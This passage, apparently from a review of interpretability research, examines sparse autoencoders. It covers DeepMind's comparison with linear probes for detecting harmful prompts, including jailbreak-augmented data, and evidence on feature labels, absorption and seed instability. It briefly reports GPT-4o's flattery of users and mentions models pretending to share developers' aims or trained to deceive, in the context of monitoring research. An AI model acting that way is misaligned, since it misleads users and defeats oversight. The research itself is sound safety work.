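The essay instead recommends representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. This method finds patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, and then strengthens or weakens them. SAEs differ from it less than the essay suggests, since an SAE feature is also a direction across many neurons. In *SAE vs. RepE*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, the original poster saw no reason why both methods couldn't be valuable. One commenter favoured continuing SAE research but had little interest in applying SAEs to yet another model without baselines, which is close to what Casper had asked for.

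In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, the philosophers and computer scientists Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the charge that the field is "reductionist". They point out that a mechanism in biology can be an interaction of molecules, cells or whole organs, and that no one level is the truly mechanistic one. Researchers can therefore study a model's mechanisms at a higher level than single neurons. This answers the comparison to tracking molecules, but not the problem of unusual cases or the poor record. They also argue that people should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, which makes usefulness part of the test again.

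Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, addressed the complexity argument without naming the essay. He argued that neural networks ought to be easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists have not given up. Potts works on interpretability and calls it one of his favourite research areas, but he agreed with the critics about safety, where he thought the field had "not really come close" to its goal. His example was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had become extremely flattering to its users. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, interpretability played no part in finding or fixing the problem.

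The gap had not closed by November 2026, when *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field's work on safety, noted that researchers can identify a mechanism and confirm its causal role without being able to control the behaviour reliably. Potts had said that if his livelihood depended on judging the risk from a model, he would rely on massive adversarial testing of its behaviour in the near term and invest in interpretability for the time when such tests began to fail.

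## Google DeepMind's decision to step back from sparse autoencoders

Casper had wanted the people who build SAEs to test them against simpler methods on a practical task. Google DeepMind's interpretability team did so in early 2025, and the SAEs performed worse. The team had made SAEs the centre of its work and had picked a task on which it thought they might do better than the simpler methods.

### From scaling up to looking for a test

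In April 2024, Google DeepMind's team mainly aimed to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic research on how they work. It later released Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, a Google family of open models.

In April, the team already had no way to check an SAE against a language model's true features, because nobody has a list of them. It had tried training SAEs on toy models instead, including some made with Tracr, a tool that turns a short program into a transformer so that researchers know in advance what the model computes. But it was hard to compress such a model into fewer dimensions, as superposition requires, without changing the program it runs. Another toy model worked but was too simple to stand in for a language model.

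A year later Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues still had no such list. They thought SAEs were clearly finding far more structure than chance would produce. But the features that activate on an arbitrary sentence in Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, often lack a clear explanation. The team had come to doubt that SAEs would ever recover a model's true concepts, and wasn't sure that a model has such a set.

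Even an imperfect picture of a model's computation might be enough to tell whether the model is only pretending to share its developers' aims. The team therefore asked whether SAEs are useful despite their imperfections. They argued that if SAEs are going to help with a problem that hard, they should already let researchers do something that is difficult without them. To test this, the team chose a task that could be described without mentioning interpretability, and compared SAEs with well-built simpler methods. The team would have been encouraged even if the SAE had done slightly worse, provided it was doing something noticeably different from the simpler method.

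This reasoning is sensible but not conclusive, since a method that is not yet useful can still be a step towards something useful. Smith and colleagues admitted that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from one that will soon be fixed.

### Detecting harmful intent

The DeepMind team wanted a task that they could score objectively, that other people cared about, and that might suit SAEs. They chose detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts of a different kind from those in training. The label "harmful" described the request, regardless of whether the model would have refused it.

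For training, the team took harmful prompts from the HarmBench dataset and harmless ones from the Alpaca dataset. It added jailbreaks, wording designed to get around a model's safeguards, to some of the harmful prompts. It also made some alarming prompts innocent by changing the request, for example to ask only how many words the text contained. The out-of-distribution test used other datasets, with jailbreaks and innocent instructions that had not appeared in training. One of these datasets contains harmless prompts that models often refuse because they look toxic. There were 4,046 training, 1,014 validation and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

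The team used Gemma 2 9B IT, a 9-billion-parameter model that Google had tuned to follow instructions. It read the model's activations at layer 20, where probing worked most reliably. Taking the highest value across the whole prompt generally gave the best results, though using only the token that ends the user's message worked about as well.

The team measured success by AUROC, which is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect probe gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations got 1.0 on both the training and validation sets and 0.999 out of distribution.

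The SAE probes did worse than the linear probe. A probe that used the single best feature could not fit the training set. The team then tried probes with between 2 and 50 features. It chose the features either by taking those whose average activation differed most between harmful and harmless prompts or by fitting a regression with a sparsity penalty, and the two methods gave similar results. Five features were enough to close most of the gap to the linear probe, and about 20 were enough to fit the training set. These probes did almost perfectly on new prompts of the familiar kind but did worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones.

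Smith and colleagues worried that their comparison had been unfair. The Gemma Scope SAEs for chat models had been trained on ordinary web-style text formatted as user messages, not on conversations in which the model replied, so they might have missed features that matter in chat. The team trained new SAEs on chat data from scratch and fine-tuned the existing ones. Both approaches helped by about the same amount. In some cases the best single feature from a fine-tuned SAE came close to the linear probe, but overall fine-tuning closed only about half the gap. Further variations, such as resetting some features before fine-tuning or adding the probe's training prompts to the data, made no clear difference.

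Using only a few features could explain some of the shortfall, so the team also trained linear probes on the SAE's whole reconstruction. If w is the probe's direction, dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is that feature's activation, the probe reads

w · x̂ = w · b + Σ fᵢ (w · dᵢ)

A probe of this kind can draw on every active feature at once. If it still does worse than a probe on the original activation x, the likeliest reason is that the SAE left out something relevant. This is how much performance the team lost by probing the reconstruction:

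| SAE | Training set | New prompts of the same kind | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss hardly matters on familiar prompts. Out of distribution, the loss is 0.048. If that is a difference in AUROC, the SAE probe ranks about one pair of prompts in 20 in the wrong order, compared with about one in 1,000 for the linear probe. Fine-tuning recovered only about a fifth of that loss.

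### Why the team had expected the opposite

A linear probe is trained on labelled examples of what it has to detect, so nobody expected an SAE to beat it on familiar data. The team had hoped an SAE would have an advantage on unfamiliar data. Its argument distinguished three kinds of pattern that a probe can learn from a training set. Noise disappears on any new prompt. Spurious correlations hold throughout the original datasets but not elsewhere. For instance, if all the harmful prompts happened to end in a bracket, a probe could learn to detect brackets. The true signal holds everywhere.

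The near-perfect scores on new prompts from the same distribution showed that there was enough data to keep noise from being a problem. The difference out of distribution therefore had to come from how well each probe separated the true signal from spurious correlations. Smith and colleagues had assumed that harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger and violence, and that an SAE would represent each with one feature or a small group of them. A probe limited to a few features would then have to rely on the important ones. A linear probe can adjust thousands of numbers, so it is more able to fit coincidental patterns in the dataset.

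They offered four explanations of why this had gone wrong, and guessed that the truth was a mixture.

| Possible explanation | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts | Even a perfect SAE might fail here. The concept may also just be vague, but then it is odd that the linear probe did so well |
| The SAE learned the relevant concepts in a muddled form | Better training might help |
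| Some of the relevant directions are missing from the dictionary | Better training might help |
| The dictionary contains spurious patterns as well as real ones | People could remove the misleading features by hand |

Only the first explanation would be a fundamental problem for SAEs, but the experiment cannot separate it from the others. The team said it was now less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data.

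Later work gives some support to the idea that SAEs fall short partly because of how they compute their features. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tests methods on new combinations of known concepts. In one toy example, concepts 1 and 2 occur together in training, as do 2 and 3, but 1 and 3 never do. An SAE failed to reconstruct the new pair even when it had been given the correct answers in training. Sparse coding, which solves for the best few features separately for each input, succeeded. Linear probes also failed on new combinations when there were more concepts than dimensions. On this view, sparse features can still be worth looking for even when a linear probe outperforms an SAE. DeepMind's team had tried something similar to sparse coding in April 2024, when it discarded the encoders of trained SAEs, kept their dictionaries, and calculated the feature activations separately for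 each input. It called the usual encoder "a weak function with a range of issues". The team did not report trying this method on harmful intent.

### The question-mark feature

The SAEs did have one clear success. In an early version of the experiment, the team found that one of the features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. They checked the data and found questions only in the harmless dataset, because all the harmful prompts were instructions. A probe could therefore have scored well by detecting questions rather than harm.

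The team removed this and other formatting differences before running the main comparison. That also helped the linear probe, which would presumably have learned the same shortcuts otherwise, so the final scores somewhat understate what the SAEs contributed. Smith and colleagues weren't sure they would have noticed the flaw using linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data. But Kantamneni and colleagues had exposed similar flaws by running a linear probe over ordinary text and reading the passages that scored highest, so the SAE feature, though useful, may not have been necessary.

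The team also learned more from it about the dataset than about Gemma. Smith and colleagues pointed out that researchers could use an SAE on a small open model to clean data meant for a much larger one.

### How well the linear probe's score has held up

The team was as surprised by the linear probe's success as by the SAEs' failure, and concluded that such probes worked well, needed little compute and were ready for practical use. Later tests have been less favorable. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), one probe on Gemma 3 27B scored 99.4% on prompts like those in its training data, but 0% on HarmBench and 1.2% on AdvBench, two unfamiliar datasets of harmful prompts. DeepMind's team had used HarmBench for training and AdvBench in its out-of-distribution test.

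These figures conflict with an AUROC of 0.999 less than they seem to, because AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks prompts, and a working alarm also needs a threshold. If every harmful prompt in a new dataset scores 0.4 and every harmless one scores 0.1, the probe ranks them perfectly and its AUROC is 1, but an alarm that goes off at 0.5 will miss every harmful prompt. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold chosen on one dataset does not carry over to another. On an independent set of prompts, its probes also flagged between 29% and 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

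In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at DeepMind used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team included Nanda, Conmy and Rohin Shah, who had worked on the 2025 post. Probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, where the harmful part may be a few words in a large document. The team got better results by combining more varied training data with new probe designs, including one that relies on the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average. The best probes did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing only the uncertain cases, fewer than one in ten, to the language model gave better results than using it on everything. Google has since put probes based on this work into Gemini, though they do little to stop attackers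 who keep adapting.

The practical conclusion of 2025 was largely right, but the score of 0.999 made the problem look easier than it is. The SAE probes still did worse than the linear probe on the same prompts, though it is unclear whether they would do worse by as much on a harder test.

### What the team announced

Smith and colleagues announced that they were "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", meaning work on understanding and improving SAEs themselves. They would keep SAEs as one of their tools. They speculated that the field was "over-invested" in SAEs, but explicitly denied that SAEs were useless or that everyone should stop working on them.

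The DeepMind researchers found their own result disheartening, but it alone was not enough to change their course. They also cited parallel papers in which SAEs had disappointed at probing, steering and removing knowledge from a model, and known defects such as features that fail to activate when they should. They thought no single failure should count for much, because nobody yet knew which tasks suited SAEs. But if SAEs were a big step forward, they argued, "it should not be so hard to find compelling scenarios where they beat baselines". Most of the successes they knew of were niche or contrived, though they saw some promise in auditing models and in finding patterns in labelled text.

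The DeepMind team was also pessimistic about methods derived from SAEs, including transcoders, which are sparse networks that imitate a model's MLP layers. The next day, Anthropic published its two papers on attribution graphs, which depend on transcoders.

The team planned instead to compare versions of a model, study models deliberately trained to deceive, and study models that reason at length before answering. It was open to returning to SAEs if someone made progress on their main defects, and it still thought SAE research was worth doing if researchers focused less on reconstructing activations slightly more accurately and more on finding out why SAEs fail. It cited Matryoshka SAEs as a hopeful example, because a fairly small change to the training loss seemed to ease some of the defects. In December 2025, the team adopted the practical outlook behind this decision as its general strategy.

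Nanda was blunter in conversation. In *White-box Methods for AI Control* (2025), Joshua Clymer of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research asked whether the team had given up on SAEs. Nanda replied "Basically", to laughter. That word alone was misleading, and the longer answer that followed was close to the written one. Nanda called it "so hopeless" to expect the right SAE to decipher a model's true concepts perfectly, but still thought SAEs a lot better than nothing when researchers are confused and need new hypotheses.

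### The exchange on X

Tom McGrath of Goodfire began the exchange by saying the post had left him a bit confused. He said he cared about interpreting models, not about SAEs as such, and was excited about methods that learn without labels because he considered them "the only way to actually learn something new".

Nanda replied that people had originally hoped SAEs would find things nobody had thought to look for, represent concepts crisply, and break a model down completely. The first hope still looked promising but was a weaker claim on its own, and the team had tested the other two. Nanda thought that if an SAE gave a complete and crisp breakdown into understandable concepts, it should have done better at detecting harmful intent.

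Marks disagreed with that inference, arguing that even an SAE that broke activations down perfectly might not produce probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. On this view, the team had tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. That is an interesting question, but it is not specifically about SAEs, and Marks had seen no strong reason to expect the answer to be yes.

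Marks thought the results showed a limit of interpretability in general, because a linear probe that only classifies prompts does not help anyone understand the model. When such a probe performs best, interpretability is less necessary than people had supposed. Marks was also disappointed by the tasks researchers had been choosing, and thought they had shown bad judgement about where interpretability could realistically help.

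Nanda accepted that the choice of tasks could be much better and asked for suggestions. He would have found a close second place acceptable, but he still thought a large gap suggested that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a real concept in the model or because the SAEs were bad. He added that team members disagreed about how much weight the experiment deserved.

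Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the post, agreed with most of what Marks had said and had indeed become less hopeful about interpretability in general. Conmy still thought that SAEs and Anthropic's new work on transcoders had achieved too little for the effort the field had put into them.

As Marks persuasively argues, the claim that a perfect SAE would make a better probe assumes that the concept in question is a simple combination of the model's own concepts. Smith and colleagues had listed the failure of this assumption among their explanations. Nanda's practical reply is also persuasive, because someone who wants to catch harmful prompts has little use for a perfect breakdown that doesn't help catch them.

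### Approximate understanding

In the comments on LessWrong, a member of the DeepMind team compared SAEs to clustering, which sorts data into groups without labels. They said clustering is good for a first look, but the groups often have strange gaps and boundaries, and a method that uses labels will probably do better once you have a definite hypothesis. Marks agreed, and was happy to call SAEs a tool for fancy clustering with some connection to the model's mechanisms.

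Marks had never thought that safety depended on a complete and exact account of a model. Marks argued that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. The DeepMind team ran its experiment for much the same reason. But Marks conceded that many people, perhaps most, had been excited about SAEs as a step towards enumerative safety. Marks wrote that these people could reasonably feel that SAEs had fallen short, and that they "probably do have a big update to make".

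They still differed over where approximate understanding would be useful. Marks attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering unanticipated problems, and suspected that Nanda and colleagues attributed nearly all of it to that. Marks expected most of the value to come from cases in which people know what they are worried about but cannot collect data that isolates it. For example, a model might output the answer it represents as correct, or the answer it predicts you would consider correct. These answers match whenever you are right and the model accurately represents both the correct answer and your view. Labels you write can't distinguish the two behaviors, because you will mark your own mistakes as correct. Another commenter doubted that this would come up much in practice if people put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability.

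DeepMind's team had thousands of labelled prompts, so its experiment was not a case of this kind. The team also used a formula to choose the features. Marks thought that in a fairer test, people would read the features' labels and decide which features a classifier may use, as Marks and colleagues had done with a method called SHIFT.

Marks did not object to practical tests as such. In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* (2025), a post promised during the exchange, Marks asked researchers to show that their methods can beat others "in a fair fight", even on a toy problem. A win was meant to show that an insight is neither illusory nor trivial. In a fair fight, every method has the same data and the same access to the model, and competitors cannot collect the missing labels, although in practice they often could. DeepMind's team was more interested in which methods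 work when such easy solutions are allowed.

### Was it the wrong test?

One commenter on LessWrong went further than Marks, writing that SAEs are appealing because they might find the concepts a model actually uses, but that the team had started from a human concept and looked for it in the model. With clean labelled data, a linear probe is close to the ideal tool for that job. An SAE's reconstruction holds strictly less information than the original activation, so the SAE started at a disadvantage.

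The commenter imagined a model that has no concept of harmful intent but has a similar one, "schmarmful" intent, which agrees with the human concept 98% of the time. An SAE that found the model's concept perfectly would still do worse than a probe trained on the human one, but only in the cases where the two differ. The commenter compared this to a general whose foreign troops have their own idea of honour, which he can use to predict what they do even if it differs from his. On this view, a better test would be to predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it is about to refuse.

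This is a good objection to the conclusion that SAEs fail to find the model's own concepts, which the experiment can't establish. It is much weaker against the team's decision, because people who monitor a model care about harm as humans understand it. If SAEs faithfully capture the model's concepts but those concepts are of little help in detecting harm, then SAEs are less useful for that purpose than people had hoped. Smith and colleagues had anticipated this point, writing that it would be bad if well-functioning SAEs did not isolate concepts like this one.

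Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) generalised the objection in *Position*. SAEs had lost on tasks where the researcher supplies the concept, such as asking whether a text is about dogs, but had done well on tasks where the researcher is looking for the concept, such as asking what makes readers click on a headline. They concluded that the negative results needn't discourage the use of SAEs for discovery. DeepMind's team had said something similar, so the two sides differ mostly over how much that use is worth. Nanda told Marks that most of the good applications of SAEs were of this kind. He leaned towards thinking that discovery should be a central focus of the field, but could see good arguments either way.

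Some experimental evidence also suggests that a probe can be accurate without relying on what the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in the same model and layer as the DeepMind team. They gave Gemma factual statements, instructed it to answer deceptively, and ranked the SAE's 16,384 features twice, once by how closely each feature's direction lined up with the probe's and once by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to the feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

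When they then removed features that ranked highly on both lists, between 13% and 27% of answers changed, depending on how many features they removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6% of answers, and removing random ones changed 1%. Part of this difference arises because the researchers had selected the first group for its influence on the answer. The difference also narrowed, to 12% against 8.5%, when they chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. The analysis also assumes that the SAE's features are the right units, which is disputed. Still, the results support the commenter's point that what a probe uses and what drives the model's answer can be rather different.

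*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports a contrary result on a task much closer to DeepMind's. A sparse probe generalised better than an ordinary one to unfamiliar adversarial prompts when its features had a causal role in the model's refusals. DeepMind's team had chosen features by how well they matched the labels on the training prompts, and this kind of matching also leads a probe to depend on question marks.

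## Do the labels say what the features really respond to?

Marks thought a fair test would let people read the features' labels and choose which features a classifier may use. That test depends on accurate labels, as do nearly all the other claims researchers have made about features, from the scam email feature to the chain from Dallas through Texas to Austin. But a label is a guess based on a sample of texts, and it can be wrong in several ways.

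### How researchers make and score a label

Nobody can read through millions of features, so a language model does most of the labelling. Smith and colleagues describe a typical procedure. The labelling model receives the texts on which a feature fires most strongly, some texts from each lower range of activation, and some on which the feature does not fire. It writes a description of what makes the feature fire, then estimates the feature's highest activation in each of a set of new texts. The score is the rank correlation between these estimates and the true values, which is 1 if the estimates put the texts in exactly the right order and about 0 if their order is unrelated to the true one. In simpler versions, the model only predicts whether the feature fires on each text, and the score is the number of correct predictions.

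These tests become too easy if they rely on the strongest activations. When half the test texts are a bridge feature's strongest examples and the other half are random, the labelling model only has to tell texts about bridges from texts about other things. In 2023 Anthropic's team made a similar criticism of an earlier scoring method, which in effect tested whether a model could tell large activations from zero. When Jermyn scored each range of activation separately, the strong activations fitted the proposed meaning better than the weak ones. The team thought its features might be slightly wrong. A learned direction at a small angle to the right one will still respond to clear cases, but its weak responses will be inconsistent.

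A feature can also fail to fire on texts that its label describes. Ordinary scoring rarely catches this. If a "flower" feature fires only on roses, every text that activates it contains a flower, and random texts that don't activate it seldom contain one. Anthropic's Circuits Update of August 2024 reports that a feature often fired on one prompt but not on another that its label described equally well.

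The team built a test for this. Claude writes two sentences that are as alike as possible, except that only one involves a chosen concept, such as sarcasm, photosynthesis or a beached whale. If a feature fires on only one of the sentences, Claude looks at other texts that activate the feature and predicts which sentence activated it. If both sentences mention flowers and the "flower" feature fires on only one, Claude can only guess. In a second test, Claude sees examples for two features and has to say which feature a new text activates. The team used the tests to compare six SAE designs. The newer designs beat the original, but the tests were too coarse to rank the newer ones against each other.

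Joel Burget found both kinds of fault by reading individual features from *Scaling Monosemanticity*. From the paper's plots of how well texts fitted a feature's description at each activation level, Burget concluded that one could really trust the features only above a level of roughly 0.3 or 0.4, which few activations reached. A feature labelled as Rwanda did not fire on the word "Rwanda". One for Los Angeles fired on the city's telephone area codes, but more strongly on the unrelated tokens after them. One for Margaret Thatcher responded unevenly to the different tokens of her name. But Burget found the feature for Abraham Lincoln remarkably clean.

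Templeton and colleagues had suggested some innocent explanations for weak activations that don't fit the label. A weak activation might encode low confidence or a related idea, as when the Golden Gate Bridge feature fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. They also allowed that the SAE might be separating features badly or that their labels might be slightly off. Someone replying to Burget added that weak activations might contribute too little to matter, and suggested testing this by removing them. These explanations could account for a Golden Gate Bridge feature that fires weakly on Alcatraz, but they don't help much with a Rwanda feature that doesn't fire on "Rwanda", because anyone who searched for that feature by its label would misjudge when it fires.

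### Why a good average can mislead

Researchers usually report the average score over a random sample of features. Smith and colleagues invented a dictionary to show how badly this average can mislead. A few of its features, one for each number in the activation, rebuild the activation completely but have no particular meaning. Each of the others fires on one specific pair of adjacent tokens. These are easy to label, so they would raise the average score even though the activation can be rebuilt without them.

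Suppose the activation has 1,000 numbers and the dictionary has 100,000 features. The 99,000 word-pair features are very easy to label, so give them a score of 1, and give the other 1,000 a score of 0. The average is 0.99. But only about one word-pair feature is active on a typical token, alongside all 1,000 of the meaningless ones, which do all the work. If each feature counts in proportion to how often it fires, the score is

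(1 × 1 + 1,000 × 0) / 1,001 ≈ 0.001

No real SAE is this bad, but in the DeepMind team's SAEs, too, labels tended to score worse for features that fired more often. The team recommends reporting the weighted average alongside the plain one. It also changed the sparsity penalty so that few features fired on more than about a tenth of tokens. The weighted score stayed the same or improved. The team wasn't sure this was progress, since the change might only split one hard-to-interpret feature into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret.

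### Features that split and features with holes

Feature splitting occurs when one feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an example in one of DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs, which had one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". They do not consider this a serious problem, because a person can easily recognise both features.

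In 2023, Anthropic's team offered an explanation that made splitting look harmless. It conjectured that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of features. Many of these features would be closely related, so a small dictionary would summarize each group with one broad feature, and a larger one would fill in the detail. The team did notice that features could merge as well as split, so the pattern was more complicated than a tree.

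Chanin and colleagues found an example of feature absorption in Gemma 2 2B. One feature seemed to detect words starting with "S", and did so fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81, where 1 would mean no false alarms and no misses. But it did not fire on "short", although the model can spell the word. A feature for the word "short" itself fired instead.

The researchers compared both features with a linear probe for "starts with S". The "short" feature's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. That is about a fifth of the main feature's similarity, but the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. Removing the "short" feature made the model much worse at naming the first letter. Removing only the part of it that didn't lie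 along the probe's direction had no significant effect, so the "short" feature had absorbed the information about the letter.

The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the model represents "short" as the sum of two directions of length 1 at right angles, one for the first letter and one for the rest of the word's meaning. An SAE with a feature for each direction needs two activations of 1, for a total of 2. An SAE with a feature pointing along the sum needs only one activation of √2 (about 1.41). Both reconstruct the model's activation perfectly, but the second has a smaller penalty as long as the general "starts with S" feature stays off.

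Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When the researchers made the second feature occur only with the first, the SAE's entry for the first did not activate if the second was present. They also found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested, and changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate it.

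Even if a model has one true set of features, an SAE can lower its loss by learning different ones. The cases where a learned feature fails to fire are hard to spot, because it works on most of the words a researcher is likely to try. A feature labelled "deception" could fire on a hundred examples of lying but miss one kind of lie that has its own feature.

### Different dictionaries for the same model

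In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, including Nanda, directly tested whether there is a true set of units. They call a set canonical if it is unique and complete and its units cannot be divided further.

To test for completeness, they copied features from larger SAEs into smaller ones, using GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. Some of the copied features improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, which means it had not captured some information at all. Others made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated information the smaller SAE had already captured, though they could replace its own versions. To test whether features could be divided, they trained a second SAE on the first one's decoder directions. It split a feature for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

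A larger dictionary therefore does not necessarily get closer to the basic units. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, so that only one is active. The sparsity penalty favours the nine, although the six are more basic. The researchers were unsure whether canonical units exist, and advised people to try several dictionary sizes and keep the one that suits the task.

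Dictionaries also differ when only the seed changes, meaning the random numbers that an SAE starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired each feature in one SAE with a partner in another so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the same partner's. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their features. Two with about 33,000 features each, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of a typical SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

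Some of the unshared features had good labels. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, whose label scored 0.865 out of 1, and the other SAE had no similar feature. Each SAE evidently lacked interpretable features that another had, which is a problem for efforts to list all of a model's features.

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers train the SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement among SAEs with the original sparsity penalty than among TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features on each token. Earlier studies of smaller dictionaries had found over 90% agreement on GPT-2. Agreement also rises with longer training, so a low match rate can partly reflect short training. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports that the overlap between seeds kept rising during training and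 reached about 20% after 200 million activations, under a much stricter threshold of 0.9.

The unshared features also seem to matter less. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but many features reappeared nearly every time and a smaller group almost never did. The researchers switched off some stable features and four times as many unstable ones, to make up for the unstable ones firing less often. Losing the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more. Labels for unstable features were also more superficial, with 39% containing the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable features.

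Still, the unstable features were more than noise, because together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run. Each run divided that region differently, just as two people can draw different axes on the same map and both describe every point correctly. The label of an individual feature in such a region therefore partly reflects how one run happened to divide it.

All this could mean that a true set of features exists and SAEs are bad at finding it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested that possibility on artificial data whose true features they knew. They built activations of 100 numbers from 3,200 invented features, about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs accounted for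 about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. When every feature was equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them and the other three designs found almost none.

So SAEs can fail to find a true set of features even when one exists and their reconstruction is fairly accurate. The experiments on real models can't show whether those models have such a set, but they are evidence against an SAE's dictionary being a copy of it. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating a dictionary as one useful way to divide up a model's activations, which also fits the evidence that a large group of features recurs.

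### The dead salmon

In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (January 2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested what happens when there is nothing for an SAE to find. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three versions of the same models with random weights. In the first, they replaced every weight with random numbers of the same average size and spread. In the second, they randomized the weights but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input. The third was the model before any training. As a control, they gave the trained model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a token had a different input each time it appeared.

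They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B write the labels. The same model then read texts with certain tokens marked and used the label to judge whether the feature fired on those tokens. The scores for the random models were close to those for the trained ones, while the control did much worse. Ten times as much training text made little difference in the two models they checked. A random model has learned no computation, so a label that scores well for one of its features can't be describing a learned computation.

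On X and LessWrong, people compared this and other new SAE papers to a well-known neuroscience stunt in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain activity because they had left out a standard statistical correction. By this analogy, if SAEs find meaning in a network that has learned nothing, their findings in real models may be no better. One LessWrong user asked how seriously to take this, since so many talented people seemed unlikely to be wrong.

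Leo Gao of OpenAI replied that the fault lay in how researchers evaluate SAEs. Gao would "strongly bet" that features from random networks were qualitatively much worse than those from real language models. Others pointed to the control with shuffled weights in Anthropic's first SAE paper. Many of that control's features fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Other features fired on apparently arbitrary bits of code or mathematical typesetting, and the team could not make sense of them.

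A feature that fires on one token is the easiest kind to label and check, so it can get as high an average score as a feature for an abstract idea. One commenter noted that the example features from a random model in Heap and colleagues' appendix were all of this kind. The commenter had seen a feature in a trained model that tracked position in the text, and didn't expect a random model to produce one. They still considered the study a new and valid contribution, because the researchers had tested random weights and controls across many layers and run many other experiments.

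Heap and colleagues had already measured part of this difference. In trained models, but not in random ones, features in later layers fired on a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract ideas. A later version of the paper adds that only the trained models had features that fired on many different tokens and still matched their labels well. One of its examples shows how poor a label can be. A feature in a random model fired on "Stark", as in Tony Stark and the town of Starkville, but the labelling model described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

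The researchers have since narrowed their claim. In the first version of the paper, they suggested that SAEs give limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. In the version accepted at the 2026 ICLR conference, titled *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they state explicitly that they are not claiming SAEs learn no more from trained models than from random ones.

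The narrower claim is sound, and it affects any paper that offers a high average label score as evidence that its features are real. The dead salmon comparison goes too far, because the features from trained models differ in kind. But Anthropic's 2023 control was not a full answer to the critics, because its researchers inspected the shuffled features themselves, knowing where they came from, and the model had only one layer.

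### Scrambling the SAE instead of the model

Korznikov and colleagues reversed the test by using a trained model, Gemma 2 2B, and restricting what the SAE could learn. In one version they froze the decoder's directions at random values, and in another they froze the encoder's. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

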